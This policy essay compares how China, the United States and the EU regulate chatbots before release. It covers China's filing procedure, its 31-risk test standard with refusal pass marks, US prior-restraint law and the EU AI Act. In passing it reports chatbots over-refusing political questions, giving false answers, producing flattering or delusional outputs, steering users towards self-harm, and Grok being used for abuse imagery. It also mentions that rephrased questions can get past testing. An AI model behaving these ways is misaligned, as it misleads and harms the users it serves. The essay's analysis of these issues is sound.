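Under Article 4, chatbots must uphold "Core Socialist Values". They may not incite subversion, harm the nation's image or undermine social stability. The same article prohibits ethnic hatred and obscenity, requires companies to prevent discrimination, and protects people's reputation, privacy and psychological well-being. Article 9 makes the company responsible as the producer of the content. American courts have yet to decide whether companies are responsible in this way under Section 230. A company that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities, who can suspend the service in serious cases.

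Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice, the requirement covers nearly every chatbot open to the public.

### How a company files

Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, explains the procedure from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. (Bit Wise is a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk.) The lawyers contradicted each other on some details, but the usual order was this:

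1. The company registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality.
2. If the product is a public chatbot, the company files again and submits its own safety assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. The company creates accounts that let provincial officials question the chatbot before launch.
4. If the officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again.
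5. Once the regulator is satisfied, it accepts the filing and the company can launch.

Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) still describe a double filing in *Cybersecurity 2026*. Euronews (2024) reported that the officials' questions cover political topics and President Xi Jinping.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang has described it as a registration, while Matt Sheehan argues that regulators turned it into a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. Bit Wise's evidence supports Sheehan, since officials can keep a chatbot offline for as long as they like. One lawyer said that a company can't really fail, because it can always change the model and try again. But a company that is never refused may have nothing to appeal against. The regulator also publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't tell how many companies gave up.

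By August 2024, 190 models had completed the process. The latest notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), puts the total at 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, including 133 that had filed in the previous two months. Another 955 applications had completed a simpler local registration, which is open to products that run on a model someone else has already filed. Every product must display the name of its model and the filing or registration number.

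### Thirty-one risks

The Interim Measures don't specify how good a chatbot's answers must be. TC260, a national cybersecurity committee, set requirements in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003. A national standard with the same title, GB/T 45654-2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups, and companies must write test questions about all of them.

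| Group | Risks | Examples | Test questions per risk | Blocked keywords per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, ethnic hatred, pornography | At least 50 | At least 200 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, gender or health | At least 50 | At least 100 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets | At least 20 | No minimum |
| Other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, damage to health | At least 20 | No minimum |
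| Needs of specialised services | 2 | Badly wrong or useless medical information | At least 20 | No minimum |

Most of the 31 risks concern people or businesses. The nine kinds of discrimination include insults that Waldron would call attacks on dignity. The seven violations of other people's rights would include a chatbot falsely accusing someone of a crime.

Three risks in the first group are plainly risks to the state: subversion, damage to national security or the national image, and threats to national unity and social stability. Ethnic hatred and terrorism endanger people directly. "False and harmful information" could mean a fake cure or an unwelcome news story, and the last item covers anything else the law prohibits.

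Only three of the 31 items concern the state, but they get extra protection because they are in the first group, which has the longest keyword lists. The questions that a chatbot must refuse also come only from the first two groups.

### The pass marks

The national standard sets these thresholds for a chatbot's replies:

| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
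| Answers judged by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The 90 percent rule is in the main text, and the refusal rates are in an appendix of reference methods. TC260-003 had the same pass marks but required three checks of 1,000 answers, because keyword searches and checks by other software counted separately.

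The limit on wrong refusals stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. The questions a chatbot should answer include ones about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so it has to discuss politics and give answers that the testers accept. In one respect this is more intrusive than banning a subject, because a user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing.

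A pass mark of 90 percent also lets some chatbots through by luck. Suppose that only 89 percent of a chatbot's answers would be acceptable if testers tried every possible question. The number of acceptable answers in a random sample of 1,000 follows a binomial distribution, so the chance of at least 900 is

P = Σ C(1000, k) × 0.89^k × 0.11^(1000 − k), summed from k = 900 to 1000

which is about 0.17, or one in six.

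| True share of acceptable answers | Chance of passing one check | Chance of passing two independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 89% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 53% | 28% |
| 91% | 88% | 77% |
| 92% | 99% | 98% |

The standard requires a chatbot to pass both checks. If the checks were independent, the 89 percent chatbot's chance of passing would fall to about one in 35, but they aren't fully independent because both use questions from the same collection. A company can also repeat a check. If it ran one check four times with fresh samples and kept the best result, the same chatbot would pass that check slightly more than half the time.

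The choice of questions matters more than luck, though, because companies write their own or hire someone to do it, and easier questions would raise every score. Bit Wise also points out in *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* that the 2024 draft of the national standard did not require red-teaming, so a chatbot could pass and still give a forbidden answer to someone who rephrased the question.

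Officials' own tests make up for some of this. The national standard is only a recommendation, but provincial offices often expect better scores than it requires. NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of the minimum of 2,000, and to aim for a refusal rate of 97 percent. A Wall Street Journal report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* puts the number of questions at 20,000 to 70,000. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University that translates these standards, still doubts how closely companies will follow them when they are in a hurry to release new models.

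### What the approved chatbots are like

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek's 36 percent and Baidu's 32 percent. The highest rate for a model from outside China was 2.8 percent. Some answers were worse than refusals because they were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

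The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that weaker technology or different training data can't fully explain it. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model released before the Interim Measures took effect, refused only 10 percent of the questions. Pan and Xu caution that they can't prove regulation caused the refusals. But the standard requires companies to avoid both false information and damage to the national image, and they can't always do both when the truth is embarrassing.

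The system may also protect users. A Wall Street Journal article, reposted on Slashdot as *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*, reports that researchers outside China find Chinese chatbots safer by some measures. The chatbots produce less violence and pornography and are less likely to steer people towards self-harm. Nobody has separated the effect of government approval from that of the companies' own choices, so it is hard to say how much of this safety a government could get without the censorship.

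### Prior restraint in the United States

American courts would almost certainly strike down a copy of China's system as a prior restraint, meaning an official order or licensing rule that stops speech before anyone hears it. The Supreme Court presumes such restraints unconstitutional and is more suspicious of them than of penalties imposed afterwards. A censor can silence a speaker just by withholding permission, without the public ever learning what was blocked, while someone who faces a penalty can speak first and then defend the speech in court.

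The Court has allowed some review before release. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), it overturned a Maryland law that made cinemas get every film approved by a state board. It held that a state could require films to be submitted only if the censor had to prove that a film was unprotected, decide quickly, and go promptly to court for a final ruling. China's procedure instead puts the burden on the company, which has to satisfy the regulator and may have to repeat the process indefinitely.

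This objection depends on treating chatbot output as speech, which Judge Conway was not prepared to do in the *Garcia* case. Speakers at the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel were more willing to do so. Megan Iorio said that the greatest danger may come from people in government who want to control which viewpoints others encounter. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that the First Amendment has never been absolute. A licence that tested whether a model could attack computer systems might therefore survive a First Amendment challenge that would defeat a licence based on the model's opinions.

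### American measures short of a content licence

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. White House guidance that December told agencies to write those principles into their contracts. These content rules apply only to products the government buys, so a company can sell a different chatbot to everyone else. But companies that don't want to maintain two versions may adjust the one they sell to the public. Neutrality is also a vague standard, and the officials who apply it serve a president who has his own political opinions.

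In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about flattering and delusional outputs. They asked the companies to test for such outputs before release and to let outside auditors publish their findings without the companies' approval. These were only requests, although the attorneys general can sue.

Informal government pressure can be unconstitutional. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had sent distributors lists of books it considered objectionable, even though the commission had no power to ban them. The attorneys general are in a stronger legal position because they asked for tests of how a product behaves towards vulnerable users, not for the removal of particular opinions.

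Two other measures concern dangerous capabilities. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. That same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks, and OpenAI limited a release at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice, and Sheehan describes China's filings in similar terms.

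The MONITOR Act, proposed by Senator Adam Schiff, would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in December 2026 that the bill would create a regulator able to block dangerous models. Congress has not passed the bill. A small companion app that propositioned its users would probably fall outside both measures, because neither covers products on the basis of the offence they cause.

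### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates chatbots mainly through their developers' duties, and no official has to approve a general chatbot's answers before its launch. Anyone who releases a general-purpose model in Europe has to document it and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models, which could pose what the Act calls "systemic risk", must also test them, including with attempts to provoke failures, and reduce the risks they find. Deployers may not use manipulative techniques that cause people significant harm, and the Act requires chatbots to be recognisable as machines.

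The EU AI Act requires a formal check before release for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, though companies carry out many of these checks themselves. An amendment postponed the requirement to December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. A chatbot for casual conversation would not normally count as high-risk.

From 2 December 2026, the same amendment bans AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude or sexual images of real people, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban rules out a product without requiring officials to judge anyone's opinions, and it protects identifiable people who never agreed to appear in the images.

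Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, doubts that Europe needed another rule. The Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, and before they add a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Vergnolle examined the three annual reports X had published by then, and none assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle reports that Grok users then generated and shared at least 23,000 such images.

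The European Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed the risks before it introduced Grok's image features in Europe, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*. Ireland's data protection authority is examining whether X did the privacy assessment that European law requires. Neither investigation has established a breach, and X might argue that Grok was a separate service. Vergnolle argues that Grok belongs in the reports whether it is part of X or a related system.

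The case shows a weakness in letting companies assess themselves, because X could leave out the product that most needed examining. A regulator could fix this by specifying beforehand which products an assessment must cover, as Vergnolle recommends, and by rejecting any report that omits one. This would still not cover a start-up's companion app, since the duty to assess applies only to very large services.

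### Should chatbots need a licence?

The best reason to require a licence is that a regulator could enforce the requirement, by withholding the licence before anyone got hurt. OpenAI's advisers and Meta's safety staff could only object to a release.

A licence could also help careful companies. Without one, a company that spends three months testing a companion chatbot may lose customers to a rival that spends three days. If both needed the same approval, the careful company would lose fewer customers by waiting. But China's experience is only partly encouraging. Bit Wise was told that the procedure kept changing and that two companies might have quite different experiences, so equal treatment depends on rules that are stable as well as compulsory.

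Opponents fear political control most, and China's example supports that fear. Chinese officials who check whether a chatbot insults ethnic minorities also check what it says about Xi Jinping, and the same filters can serve both purposes. Supporters of licensing can fairly reply that courts and a free press would restrain the regulator in a democracy. But the order on federally purchased models shows that elected leaders also care about a chatbot's ideology. A future government could impose its political views through a licensing office that its predecessor had set up to prevent slurs.

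Vague categories make this easier. A developer can't know beforehand which true statements will "harm the nation's image", so the safest policy is to block anything doubtful. A licence in a democracy that prohibited "harmful" or "offensive" answers would have the same effect, even if officials never abused it. Companies' own rules can be just as vague, but a user who dislikes them can try another chatbot, whereas a national licence would apply the same wording to every chatbot.

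It is less clear whether approval favors incumbents. China's companies have to update their keyword lists every week and their test questions every month, which is easier for a large firm. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, some of the biggest competitors, also helped draft the national standard used for testing. But with 1,245 filings, the market hardly looks closed. The simpler registration also makes it easy to launch a product that runs on a filed model. This may protect the companies that own those models more than it protects established chatbots, because small deployers can avoid trouble by renting a filed model.

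Licensing also works poorly for products that change every few weeks. Under the Chinese standard, companies are supposed to repeat their own assessment after an important update, but Bit Wise notes that the draft didn't make clear which updates count as important. A regulator that reviewed only new models would have missed the instructions behind Grok's outburst in July 2025, but reviewing every change would delay fixes.

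### A short list of illegal outputs

A government could base a chatbot's license only on whether it produces a few kinds of output that are illegal in themselves. Child sexual abuse material is the obvious candidate, followed by sexual images of real people who have not consented. Officials would have little room to punish opinions, developers would know what to avoid, and a small company could use a standard set of tests provided by the regulator.

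Limiting the list to illegal content would not keep it short, however, since China's list also bans whatever Chinese law prohibits. The licensing law would have to name each category and require new legislation to add another. It should also adopt the safeguards from *Freedman*, so that a company could launch after a fixed period unless the regulator persuaded a court to block the launch.

Some illegal text would not fit on the list. A threat written for a crime novel becomes illegal only when someone sends it to a real person, and nobody can tell whether an accusation is defamatory without knowing whether it is true, so a test before release can't settle either case. Even for clear categories, a pass mark of 90 percent would be far too low. As with replies that encourage suicide, testers would need millions of attempts without a failure to be confident that the failure rate was low enough.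 They would also need legal protection while trying to generate images that are a crime to make.

A narrow licence avoids most of the political objections because it does not cover most objectionable outputs. It would not stop a chatbot from using a slur against the woman with the cover letter, flattering someone into not apologising or making a sexual advance to an adult who wanted a friend. Governments could deal with those faults by making companies test for them and publish the results, with penalties for leaving out any product, including the riskiest chatbot. The company would still decide whether to launch.
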